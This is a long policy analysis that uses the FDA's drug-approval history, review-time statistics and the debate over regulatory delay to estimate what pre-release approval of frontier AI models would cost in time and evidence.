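# What the FDA's Drug Approval Record Suggests About Approving Frontier AI Before Release

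## How drugs are approved before sale, and what the same rule would mean for AI

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, has reviewed the evidence and approved it. Over the past decade, some lawyers, researchers and technology executives have proposed a similar rule for artificial intelligence. The proposal now focuses on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The FDA has reviewed drugs before sale since 1938, and its record of review times, refusals and costs provides some basis for estimating how the same rule would affect AI.

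### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of rule approval regulation. Under their definition, a regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, such as selling it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Both the testing and the power to refuse matter. A permit that anyone can get by filling in a form restricts entry to a market but produces no evidence. If the regulator can require tests but can't refuse permission, the decision stays with the firm.

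Several milder rules are often confused with approval. Under a notification rule, a firm tells the government what it has found and carries on. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers of certain large models to report test results but did not require official approval. In an audit, an outsider checks the firm's product or conduct, but a bad result does not by itself stop a release. Liability applies after harm has been done, when a court makes the firm pay for it. All of these can be used alongside approval, as they are for drugs.

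Firms behave differently when a regulator can block a product based on its test results. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the regulator usually sets a higher bar for going to market than the firm would set for itself, so firms test more and follow the regulator's methods more closely. A company with more products on the way also has reason to maintain a good reputation with the agency, since that can shorten the next review. This incentive would presumably be even stronger for an AI developer that releases several models a year than for a drug company. By Carpenter and Ezell's account, the main expense of approval regulation is the experiments that come before the decision, and the decision itself costs comparatively little.

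### The path of a drug

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving it to people, the company files an Investigational New Drug application. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, the application contains the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details, plans for the proposed trials and any earlier results in humans. The company must then wait 30 calendar days. The FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application* explains that this gives the agency time to check that the trial will not expose its subjects to unreasonable risk. The FDA can delay or stop the trial by imposing a clinical hold, but it rarely does. More often it sends comments on the trial's design. If the 30 days pass without a hold, the trial may begin.

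The formal wait before a first human trial is short, but preparing for it can take much longer. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) states that some companies had been submitting more manufacturing data than a first human trial requires, and estimates that keeping to the requirements could save them 6 to 12 months. In September 2026 the agency launched a pilot program that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to reach human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The time-saving estimate is the agency's own and may be too high, but it suggests that a firm unsure of what a reviewer wants can spend far more time on excess preparation than on the waiting period.

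Human testing normally runs through three phases. Phase 1 tests the drug in 20 to 100 people over several months to identify the dose the body tolerates and the acute side effects. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients over several months to two years. This phase is too small to establish whether the drug works, but it adds safety data and helps researchers design the final trials. Phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and must demonstrate a benefit. Because these trials are larger and longer, they also reveal rarer side effects that earlier trials missed.

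According to the FDA's rounded figures, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3. Multiplying these rates suggests that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases. The company usually decides whether to continue after a disappointing trial, so the FDA never rules on most of the drugs that fail.

For decades the FDA generally expected two large controlled trials before it would approve a drug. In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced that one such trial, together with confirmatory evidence, would normally be enough. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad headed its center for biologics, which are medicines made from living sources. Confirmatory evidence can include animal models, data from a related disease or results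 for similar drugs. Congress had allowed approval on this basis since 1997, but it had not been the default. Former senior FDA officials who spoke to Al-Faruque (2026) for *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

After its trials, the company submits a marketing application, which is either a New Drug Application or, for a biologic, a Biologics License Application. It includes everything from the animal studies to phase 3, along with proposed labeling and any data from abroad. The FDA first checks that the application is complete. If the agency refuses to file it, it must notify the company and explain why within 60 days of receipt. If the application is complete, the review team has 6 to 10 months to decide, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. Physicians and statisticians on the team review the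 clinical data, and pharmacologists review the animal studies. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented, altered or withheld data. The agency may also ask an advisory committee of outside experts about difficult questions. The team then makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides.

If the FDA decides to approve the drug, it and the company settle the wording of the label, which states what the drug is for and how to use it. If the agency will not approve the application as it stands, it sends a complete response letter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Complete response letter to the applicant* (2012) requires that letter to describe the specific deficiencies. A company can fix some of these by answering questions about data it already has, while others require a new trial. The company may do the work and apply again, appeal, or give up.

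The FDA continues to regulate a drug after approving it. Companies must report serious side effects, and the agency inspects factories, can call for new warnings and can take a drug off the market. It also often asks for further trials, but by then it has lost its best means of getting them done, which is withholding approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

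### Where the veto came from

The 1906 Food and Drugs Act banned adulterated and mislabeled drugs from interstate trade, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, but firms could still sell new drugs without anyone's permission. In 1937 a Tennessee company put an antibacterial drug into a sweet-tasting liquid for children without testing the mixture. The liquid was a poison related to antifreeze, and it killed 107 people. A reform bill had been stalled in Congress for five years, and *Part II* of the FDA's own history credits the public outcry with getting it passed. The 1938 law required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA failed to act within 60 days, a company could start selling the drug anyway, according to the agency's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

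Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave for morning sickness, led Congress to tighten its drug law. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve the drug because the company's evidence of safety consisted more of anecdote than of clinical study. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects, which turned out to affect thousands of babies. The drug never went on sale in the United States. Until then, companies could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected. The amendments of 1962 required the FDA's express approval first and gave the agency 180 days to decide. They also required companies to prove through controlled trials that a drug worked, and to obtain the informed consent of the people they tested it on. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved on safety alone between 1938 and 1962, it found about a third of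 them ineffective.

The FDA's veto kept thalidomide from being sold in the United States, but the company had already sent the drug to some 1,200 American physicians, and the FDA counts 17 American births with deformities tied to it. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, explains that this was legal because the 1938 law let doctors try a new drug on any number of patients as long as they called it an experiment. Requiring approval only before sale would leave a similar gap for AI, because a great deal can happen to a model before any customer sees it.

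### The life of a frontier model

A developer builds a frontier model in stages. The first and most expensive is pre-training, in which thousands of specialized chips adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until it predicts text and other data well. A large run can take months. In post-training, the developer turns the result into a usable assistant or agent by showing it examples of good work and rewarding good answers. Testing overlaps with both stages. Engineers score the model on standard sets of problems, and testers red-team it, which means they deliberately attack it to find harmful outputs and other flaws. Staff may also use the model internally before its release.

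A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access, which lets it change or withdraw the model later. Or it can publish the parameters, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and it cannot be recalled.

A drug stays the same molecule while it is on sale, but developers and their customers keep changing AI models. Further training on new examples can alter a model's abilities, and so can scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through long tasks. Carpenter and Ezell warn that such changes can alter the risk of a model that has already passed its tests. An approval rule would therefore have to define which changes make a new product. Too low a threshold would leave routine updates waiting for approval, while too high a threshold could let a developer win approval for one model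 and sell what amounts to another.

### Where a veto could sit

The FDA can stop a drug at two main points, before human trials and before sale. A regulator could stop a frontier model at no fewer than three points: before training, before internal use and before public release.

Before training there is no model to examine, so a regulator could judge only the plan. That might include the size of the run, the developer's security, results from earlier or smaller models, and the conditions under which the developer would stop. The closest equivalent in drug law is the investigational application, which also relies on indirect evidence gathered before the risky step. The argument for acting this early is that an unreleased model is more dangerous than an unsold drug. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug is unlikely to be seized for other uses, while a thief could copy a model's parameters.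 They therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for a large training run, for certain later modifications, or for operating a large data center that holds such models. Large runs also use so much computing power that the companies supplying it may be able to detect them, which would help with enforcement.

A veto before internal use would come once testers can study the model, but before employees rely on it for programming or research. It would cover accidents and misuse inside the company, which a rule about sales would miss, just as the 1938 law missed thalidomide samples. It looks hard to enforce, though, because internal use may leave no trace outside the company. Testing a model also means using it, so the rule would have to define where testing ends and ordinary work begins.

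Public release is the stage closest to a drug's marketing application. The regulator would have the fullest test results and a nearly final product to review. If the developer sells access from its own servers, the agency could also reverse a mistaken approval, roughly as the FDA can withdraw a drug. It could not undo the release of an open-weight model, which is an argument for holding those models to a stricter standard. But requiring approval only at release would not protect against theft of the model or harm inside the company that developed it, and any delay would hold back a finished model that people could already be using.

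### From algorithms to frontier models

Tutt made an early and much-cited case for copying the FDA, when the main concerns were self-driving cars and medical diagnosis programs. Tutt proposed a federal agency that could set standards, require disclosure and, for the most dangerous algorithms, require approval before sale. Tutt argued that lawsuits after the event would come too slowly, because such algorithms are too complex for buyers to judge, their harms are hard to trace to anyone responsible, and some of those harms could be grave. For example, the agency might require a self-driving program to match the safety per mile of a typical vehicle driven in 2012, and might approve it only for highways. This approach assumes that the product has an intended use, as a drug does. A frontier model has no single intended use, so "safe and effective" is much harder to define.

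The idea reached a wider public in May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he favored a new agency that could grant and revoke licenses for the most capable AI efforts. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, called for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI that evaluates large-scale deployment". The two proposals differ because a license can apply to a company for years, whereas the FDA judges each product. Later that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed an FDA-style licensing scheme under the slogan "safe before sale", and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licensing.

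Opposition formed quickly. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* treated licensing as part of an "onslaught" of AI regulation, alongside compulsory audits and wider liability. Some people who want more oversight also had doubts. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warned that approval could turn into "check-box certification" and give companies a chance to capture their regulator. Carpenter and Ezell thought the conditions for an effective approval regime might not exist yet, chiefly because catastrophic risk had no well-established measures and the rules would be hard to enforce. They expected lighter rules and better testing methods to help. *Certified Safe* (2024) was more favorable, urging serious consideration of approval for frontier models and listing the groundwork a government should do first. By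 2026, a president had issued an executive order on government review before release.

Supporters of approving frontier AI before release often point to thalidomide, and opponents to patients waiting for medicines. The drug record can also help estimate how much delay and cost a system like the FDA's would impose on frontier models. By the FDA's figures, the three phases of drug trials take from about two years to more than six if run one after another, and the review of a complete application adds 6 to 10 months. On that schedule, most models would be obsolete before they reached the public. But an AI rule need not copy all of it, so a useful estimate has to separate the time a regulator spends reviewing a finished application, the testing a firm must do to produce one, and the time lost when an application is not approved the first time.

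## How long the FDA takes to review new drugs

Review time is the easiest part of the delay to measure, because the FDA publishes the dates on which it received and approved the application for each novel drug (one whose active ingredient it had not approved before). Review time here runs from the FDA's receipt of the marketing application to its approval of the drug, including any months the company spends answering a rejection. It is now typically about 8 or 12 months, depending on which of two review timetables the FDA applies, down from more than two years in the 1980s.

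### The records

The main record for long-run comparisons is the FDA's *Compilation of CDER New Molecular Entity (NME) Drug and New Biologic Approvals*. It lists every novel drug that the agency's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) approved from 1985 through 2025. It leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and blood products, which a separate center for biologics normally reviews. The accompanying data dictionary defines the receipt date as the day the first complete application arrived, so a drug that the agency first rejected and later approved keeps its original receipt date.

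The drug center also publishes an annual report on the novel drugs it approves. The report for 2025, the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), lists which drugs used a faster route, which were approved by the agency's deadline and which were approved on the first attempt.

The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, tracks how well the agency meets its review deadlines. The FDA commits to these deadlines under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, in return for fees that drug companies pay toward the cost of review. The report covers applications for old ingredients in new forms as well as for novel drugs. For example, the FDA's list of 2025 approvals, *New Drug Application (NDA) Approvals*, includes new versions of epinephrine and famotidine, which doctors have used for decades. The FDA counted 143 approved applications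 in fiscal 2025, while its drug center approved only 46 novel drugs in the calendar year. The report's medians are therefore only a rough guide to novel drugs.

### When the clock starts

The FDA gives every marketing application either a priority or a standard review. An application qualifies for priority review if the drug would treat a serious condition and significantly improve safety or effectiveness. A company can also get priority review by using a voucher. The FDA awards these vouchers, which holders may sell, for developing certain kinds of drugs, such as treatments for tropical diseases. The agency's target is to act on 90% of priority applications within 6 months and 90% of standard applications within 10 months. The goal date is the date by which the FDA has committed to act on an application.

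The FDA aims to decide on priority applications within 6 months and standard ones within 10. For novel drugs, the clock starts only after the 60-day filing check, so the company waits about 8 months from receipt for a priority decision and about 12 for a standard one. If the ingredient is an old one, the clock usually starts on receipt.

The FDA can meet a review goal without approving the drug, because a complete response letter sent by the goal date counts as on time. That letter ends the first review cycle, and a new one starts if the company resubmits. How long the company takes to resubmit depends on what was wrong. Once it does, the FDA aims to act within 2 months if the corrections are simple and within 6 months if they are substantial. The FDA may extend a goal date by 3 months if the company submits a large amount of new material during the review. Under the 1938 law, a company could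 start selling its drug if the FDA missed its deadline, but a missed goal date does not allow this.

### Faster routes for serious conditions

The FDA's four main expedited programs shorten different parts of the process. Priority review shortens only the review, cutting the FDA's target time by four months. *Special FDA designations for drug development* points out that it was never meant to speed up development. Of the 46 novel drugs approved in 2025, 21 qualified for priority review.

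Accelerated approval, which also dates from 1992, mainly shortens development. It lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. In cancer trials, for example, tumor shrinkage can stand in for longer survival. Tumors may shrink long before researchers know who has lived longer, so the trial can finish sooner. The FDA requires the company to confirm the benefit in later studies and may withdraw the drug if those studies fail. Eleven of the 2025 drugs received accelerated approval.

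The breakthrough therapy program, which Congress created in 2012, is also meant to speed up development. To qualify, a drug must treat a serious condition and show early signs in patients of being substantially better than existing treatments. FDA staff, including senior managers, then give the company intensive advice on developing the drug. Fifteen of the 2025 drugs had this status.

Fast track, which dates from 1997, is easier to qualify for, since a drug for a serious condition generally needs only the potential to meet an unmet medical need. It can shorten both development and review. The company has more contact with the FDA during development, and it can submit parts of the application as they are ready, known as rolling review, so that reviewers start reading before the rest arrives. The official receipt date is the day the application is complete, so the measured review time excludes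 any earlier reading. Eighteen of the 2025 drugs had fast track status.

A drug can use several programs at once. Journavx, a non-opioid painkiller that the FDA approved in January 2025, had fast track status, breakthrough status and priority review. A newer pilot, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, aims to cut the review to one or two months.

Most novel drugs now use at least one of the four programs, including 33 of the 46 (72%) approved in 2025. *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the head of the FDA's new drugs office had put the share at 50%, but the agency's own report names all 33 drugs, so the higher figure is more reliable. Use of such programs has been rising for decades. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) covered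 all 1,355 new drugs, biologics, and gene and cell therapies approved from 1980 through 2022. About half of those approved before the 1992 law had used a special designation or faster pathway, compared with about three-quarters of those approved after July 2012. The study also found that more than half of new drugs had benefited from designations or pathways that did not require them to address an unmet need or improve on existing treatments. If an AI regulator created a faster review for exceptional models, it could well end up using it for most models, and the standard timetable would then be a poor guide to the usual wait.

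### How review times have changed

Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found a median review time of 26.6 months for drugs approved between 1980 and the 1992 law. The median was 12.9 months over the next two decades and 9.9 months from 2012 through 2022. *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals, Regulatory Pathways, and Review Time*, a 2025 update by Rodriguez-Monguio, Seoane-Vazquez and Powers that runs through 2024, puts the latest median at 10.0 months. That figure is between 8 and 12 months because it combines priority and standard reviews.

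*FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (2020), by Jonathan Darrow of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, reports a similar decline. Their median review time was 2.8 years for 1986 to 1992 and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018, according to MPR News' *FDA approves drugs faster than ever but relies on weaker evidence* (2020). The 2.8 years is longer than Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues' 26.6 months, but the studies cover different years, and both put the old wait at more than two years.

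Review times have also become much more predictable. Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues report that the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of review times, shrank from 23.6 months before the 1992 law to 4.1 months after 2012. For a company planning a launch, this may matter almost as much as the shorter wait.

The table below gives the FDA's medians for selected years. The 1993 to 2008 medians come from the FDA's *CDER Approval Times for Priority and Standard NMEs and New BLAs* (2009), which covers novel drugs only. The 2012 and 2014 medians come from the FDA's *CDER Approval Times for Priority and Standard NDAs and BLAs*, which also covers drugs with old ingredients. Both sources group drugs by the calendar year of approval. The fiscal-year figures come from the report to Congress, which groups applications by the year the FDA received them.

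| Year | Drugs covered | Priority, median months | Standard, median months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Novel | 14.9 | 27.2 |
| 1998 | Novel | 6.2 | 13.4 |
| 2004 | Novel | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| 2008 | Novel | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| 2012 | All | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 2014 | All | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Fiscal 2016 | All | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| Fiscal 2022 | All | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Fiscal 2023 | All | 8.0 (estimate) | 15.0 (estimate) |
| Fiscal 2024 | All | 8.0 (estimate) | 11.9 (estimate) |
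| Fiscal 2025 | All | 8.0 (estimate) | 12.0 (estimate) |

Priority and standard reviews both sped up within a few years of the 1992 law, but the median for standard reviews of novel drugs then climbed back to 24.7 months in 2004. Slower work by reviewers explains only part of that increase. The FDA reports its own review time separately, and the median for the same drugs was 16.0 months. Companies probably spent much of the remaining time answering rejections. The yearly medians are also based on few drugs. In 2002, the median for priority drugs jumped to 16.3 months, but the FDA approved only seven of them that year.

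Both medians rose by two months between 2012 and 2014 because the FDA changed when the review clock started. In October 2012 it began starting the clock for novel drugs after the filing period instead of on receipt, which gave reviewers two more months. From 2004 through 2008, when the goal for priority reviews was 6 months from receipt, their median was 6.0 months every year. Reviewers generally seem to use the time they have, so the length of an AI review would probably depend heavily on the deadline that lawmakers or the agency chose. But a deadline alone is not enough. The 1962 amendments gave the FDA 180 days to decide, yet reviews still took more than two years in the 1980s, before user fees paid for more reviewers.

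In the FDA's latest report to Congress, the median time for standard applications is between 10.2 and 12.0 months in every year except fiscal 2023, when it reached 15.0. The agency attributes the increase partly to an unusually high share of applications under the review goals for novel drugs, many of which also had three-month extensions. A twelve-month goal with a three-month extension allows fifteen months, so a median of 15.0 does not by itself mean that reviewers were missing their deadlines.

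The medians for the latest three years are estimates. As the FDA explained in the previous year's report, some applications are approved several years after the agency receives them, and each late approval can change the median for the year the application was received. The fiscal 2025 estimate of 12.0 months is especially tentative. By the end of September 2025, the FDA had acted on only 4 of the 30 standard applications for novel chemicals and biologics it had received that fiscal year, so the estimate must depend heavily on what the agency expects to happen.

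For novel drugs alone, *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reported a median of 11.7 months in 2024 and described it as still creeping upward. The median was 10.6 months at the biologics center and 11.8 at the drug center, a difference Pink Sheet attributed to the biologics center having more priority reviews and fewer drugs that needed a second review cycle.

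### Approvals in 2025 and 2026

The drug center approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, close to its ten-year average of about 47, and met the goal date for 44 of them, or 96%. BioCentury's *FDA met 89% of its PDUFA goals in 2023* (2024) reports that the center met 95 to 100% of its goals every year from 2015 to 2022 before dropping to 89%. The 2025 rate was back in the 2015–2022 range even though, as Eglovitch reported, the center lost staff during 2025 and had five directors between the last month of the Biden administration and the end of the year.

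The 96% figure covers only drugs that the FDA approved. The report to Congress also counts applications that the FDA turned down, and the results are similar. Among applications for novel chemicals and biologics received in fiscal 2024, the FDA met its deadline for 38 of 40 priority applications and for 27 of the 29 standard applications whose reviews had finished or run late.

In 2025 the drug center also issued 19 complete response letters, which refuse approval at least for the time being, for 18 novel drugs. Together with the 46 approvals, this suggests that about three in ten of its decisions on novel drugs were refusals.

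The FDA approved more new drugs in 2026 than in 2025. Its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) listed 46 by October 9, as many as in all of 2025. Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), an unofficial tracker matched to the agency's list as of November 24, had 57, already the most in any year since 2018, when there were 59. The FDA's list gives approval dates but no receipt dates, so readers can't tell from it whether reviews have become faster.

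### Passing at the first attempt

The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, 39 of them (85%) on the first review cycle. Eglovitch reported that an FDA official said this rate was higher than in recent years. First-cycle approval rates were lower for applications the FDA received in fiscal 2024, at 76% for priority applications and 68% for standard ones, according to the report to Congress.

These figures differ mainly because they are shares of different groups. The 85% is a share of the drugs that the FDA approved, so it leaves out any drug that was turned down in 2025 and that its company abandoned or had yet to resubmit. The 76% and 68% are shares of the applications the FDA received, including those that failed. They also include drugs with old ingredients, not just novel drugs, and may still rise a little because some of the standard reviews had not finished.

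The FDA describes the 76% in one passage as a share of approved applications and in the summary as a share of applications filed. The summary's version is more plausible. The first-cycle share of approvals would have been close to 100%, because few applications received in fiscal 2024 would have had time to be rejected, resubmitted and approved by September 2025.

The first-cycle approval rate among incoming applications is more useful to a company estimating when it can start selling a new product. For applications received from fiscal 2015 through 2024, the yearly rate ranged from 50 to 68% for standard reviews and from 69 to 89% for priority reviews. Even in the best year, about a third of standard applications were not approved in the first cycle.

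A simple example shows how much this can add to the wait. Suppose that 100 companies submit standard applications and that 68 win approval after 12 months. The other 32 each take 6 months to fix the problems and resubmit, and the FDA takes another 6 months to review the new version, which is its goal for a substantial resubmission. Those companies win approval after 24 months. The mean is then:

(68 × 12 + 32 × 24) ÷ 100 = 15.8 months

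The median is still 12 months because more than half the companies passed at the first attempt. It does not reflect the extra year that nearly a third of the companies waited.

The example assumes that every company eventually passes and that resubmitting takes 6 months. If the FDA asked for a new trial and each resubmission took two years, the 32 companies that had to resubmit would wait 42 months. The mean would rise to 21.6 months, and the median would stay at 12. If resubmission took 6 months but only half the applications passed the first time, as in fiscal 2020, the mean would be 18 months.

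### The drugs that approval lists leave out

In reality some companies give up, so a list of approvals makes the process look quicker and more forgiving than it was. Suppose that 16 of the 32 companies in the example never resubmit. The list would contain 84 drugs with a mean review time of 14.3 months, down from 15.8, and 81% of them would have passed on the first cycle, up from 68%. These figures would improve only because the failures had dropped out of the record, not because the FDA's work had changed. The same effect probably accounts for part of the gap between the 85% for drugs approved in 2025 and the lower rates for incoming applications.

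The letters give some idea of how many drugs are at risk of dropping out. According to the American Action Forum's *Novel Drug and Biologic Development Impacts of Recent FDA Regulatory Efforts*, the FDA issued 157 complete response letters for novel drugs and biologics over a decade in which it approved just under 56 a year, or about one letter for every three or four approvals. Citeline's *Podium Finish* counted 21 letters in 2023 and 16 in 2024. A letter often only delays approval, and one drug can receive several. Forzinity, the first treatment for Barth syndrome, a rare and life-threatening disease, needed more than one review cycle before the FDA approved it in September 2025, even though it had fast track status, priority review and accelerated approval. That same month the agency began publishing its complete response letters, which should help researchers trace what happens to the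 drugs it refuses.

Even the report to Congress excludes some failures, such as applications that the FDA refused to file and those that companies withdrew within 60 days. No record of marketing applications can include the much larger number of drugs that companies abandon during trials.

The distortion could be worse with AI models. A company with a rejected drug often has good reason to try again, since the molecule may be just as useful a year later. An AI developer facing another year of corrections and review might put the work into its next model instead. The rejected model would then never appear among the approvals, and the published review times would understate the delays developers faced.

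## The case that approval would delay too much

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI models to be "proven safe" before release, as the FDA requires of drugs. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) accepted that fears of AI-assisted hacking were legitimate but called prior approval the wrong response. Other opponents revived the argument, which economists have made against the FDA since the 1970s, that a regulator with the power to refuse approval will hold back too much, and that people will suffer or die for lack of what it holds back.

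Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, argued in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in Out of Control, that requiring approval would cause too much delay. His main example is beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it reached Europe. Chilson wrote that the agency did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978, and that experts estimate this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. In a 1979 article, *Rx*, the pharmacologist William Wardell dated the angina approval to 1974 but still considered it at least six years overdue.

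### Unequal errors

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product (a Type I error) or by holding back a beneficial one (a Type II error). Critics argue that FDA officials are blamed for wrongful approvals but rarely for wrongful refusals, and so demand more proof than patients would want. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, from a website by the economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok, illustrates this with an imaginary boy. If the boy dies from a drug's side effects, reporters interview his parents and the public blames the officials who approved it. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents will probably never know the drug existed.

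Tabarrok, in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), wrote that people who die because a drug was approved too late lie in an "invisible graveyard". Researchers can estimate how many deaths earlier approval would have prevented, but can rarely say who the people were. Tabarrok also argued that wrongful approvals are easier to correct than wrongful rejections. Doctors keep observing a drug after it goes on sale, so its harms tend to come to light. There is usually no further evidence about a rejected drug, so nobody discovers the mistake.

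People who worked at the FDA have described this pressure. Alexander Schmidt, its commissioner in the mid-1970s, told Congress that the agency had lost count of the hearings criticizing its approvals but could not find one in its history that investigated a failure to approve a drug. Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when reviews averaged more than two and a half years. Miller recalled that a supervisor agreed the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Neither man was neutral, since Schmidt was defending the agency and Miller became one of its critics, but their accounts are consistent.

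Many economists find the argument persuasive. *Quotations*, another page on Klein and Tabarrok's site, lists economists who have favored loosening the FDA's control and reports finding only three published judgments to the contrary. Advocates compiled the list from published remarks, so it isn't a survey of the profession.

Regulators face less pressure to be cautious when the people waiting know what they are missing. In 1970 the FDA approved L-dopa for Parkinson's disease after only phase 2 trials, and Wardell reports that members of Congress with the disease pressed for it. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the agency's headquarters to demand experimental treatments. An AI developer with a finished model would know exactly what it was losing from a delay and could complain loudly, so an AI regulator might face more pressure to approve than the FDA usually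 does. But people who would have benefited indirectly, for example from a medicine discovered with the model's help, would be as hard to identify as the patients in Tabarrok's graveyard.

Some victims of a wrongful approval may be invisible too. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the political scientist David Seidman observed that society will spend almost any amount to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little per life saved on mine safety. If the harms of AI are as hard to trace as Tutt expected, officials may escape blame for approving a dangerous model, and their bias toward caution could shrink or even reverse.

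An incentive to be cautious also doesn't show whether the FDA's standards are in fact too strict. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to calculate this. A useless drug can look good in a trial by chance, and the usual statistical standard limits the probability of approving one to 2.5%. They used national data on death and disability to put a health cost on each kind of error, and then looked for the trial size and threshold that would minimize the total expected cost. Apart from the harm to patients during the trial itself, which their model also counts, that cost is roughly:

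P(ineffective) × α × C₁ + P(effective) × β × C₂

Here α is the probability of approving an ineffective drug and β the probability of rejecting an effective one, while C₁ and C₂ are the harms to health from those two mistakes. In a trial of a given size, lowering α raises β. C₂ is larger for deadlier diseases, so it makes more sense to tolerate a higher α for them.

The best threshold was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, about eleven times the usual one, and 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, which is stricter than usual. On these figures, the main fault is using one threshold for every disease. Tabarrok thought the study understated the harm done by caution, because it took the supply of new drugs as fixed even though expensive trials discourage companies from developing them. Montazerhodjat and Lo themselves wrote that calling regulators too conservative without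 specifying the burden of disease was "uninformed and vacuous".

The same formula could describe an AI review, but nobody has comparable data on how much harm either mistake would do. If a dangerous model could do enormous harm, C₁ would be very large, and the formula would favor strictness for that model even though it favors leniency for pancreatic cancer drugs.

### Peltzman's estimate of the loss

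*Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) sets out Klein and Tabarrok's evidence. It calls a 1973 paper by the Chicago-school economist Sam Peltzman the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA. Peltzman examined the 1962 amendments, which first required proof that a drug worked.

The amendments were supposed to stop patients from wasting money on useless drugs. As Seidman explains, Peltzman reasoned that if doctors before 1962 had believed exaggerated claims, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they learned the truth. Peltzman compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that there had been little waste to prevent.

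Peltzman estimated the effect of the amendments with a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from earlier changes in demand, such as changes in the number of prescriptions and in spending on doctors. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962, used it to predict how many drugs would have appeared afterwards under the old law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas report in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that companies introduced 233 drugs with new active ingredients in the United States from 1957 to 1961, 93 from 1962 to 1966, and 76 from 1967 to 1971.

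Peltzman estimated that the amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300 to $400 million a year through fewer new drugs and less information about those drugs, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was about $250 to $350 million a year, in the dollars of the time. Peltzman was much less certain about safety. The amendments did not seem to have prevented much harm by then or to have held back any extraordinary advance, but Peltzman thought the country would probably do better to accept a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major new treatments.

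FDA officials replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and that the number of important ones had been stable for 22 years. The earlier decline was not a strong objection, because Peltzman had allowed for it in his model and found that the relationship between demand and new drugs changed with the amendments. Peltzman answered that the FDA's criteria for importance were subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change. Grabowski and colleagues report that most academic lists also showed a decline.

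More seriously, Peltzman blamed the law for everything the model failed to predict. Thalidomide had made doctors and drug companies more cautious. Safety tests were becoming more elaborate, and companies might have adopted them without being told to. The easiest discoveries may also have already been made in the 1950s. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the senators that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Commissioner Schmidt pointed out that the number of new drugs was also falling in England, France and Germany, and took this as a sign that the field was maturing.

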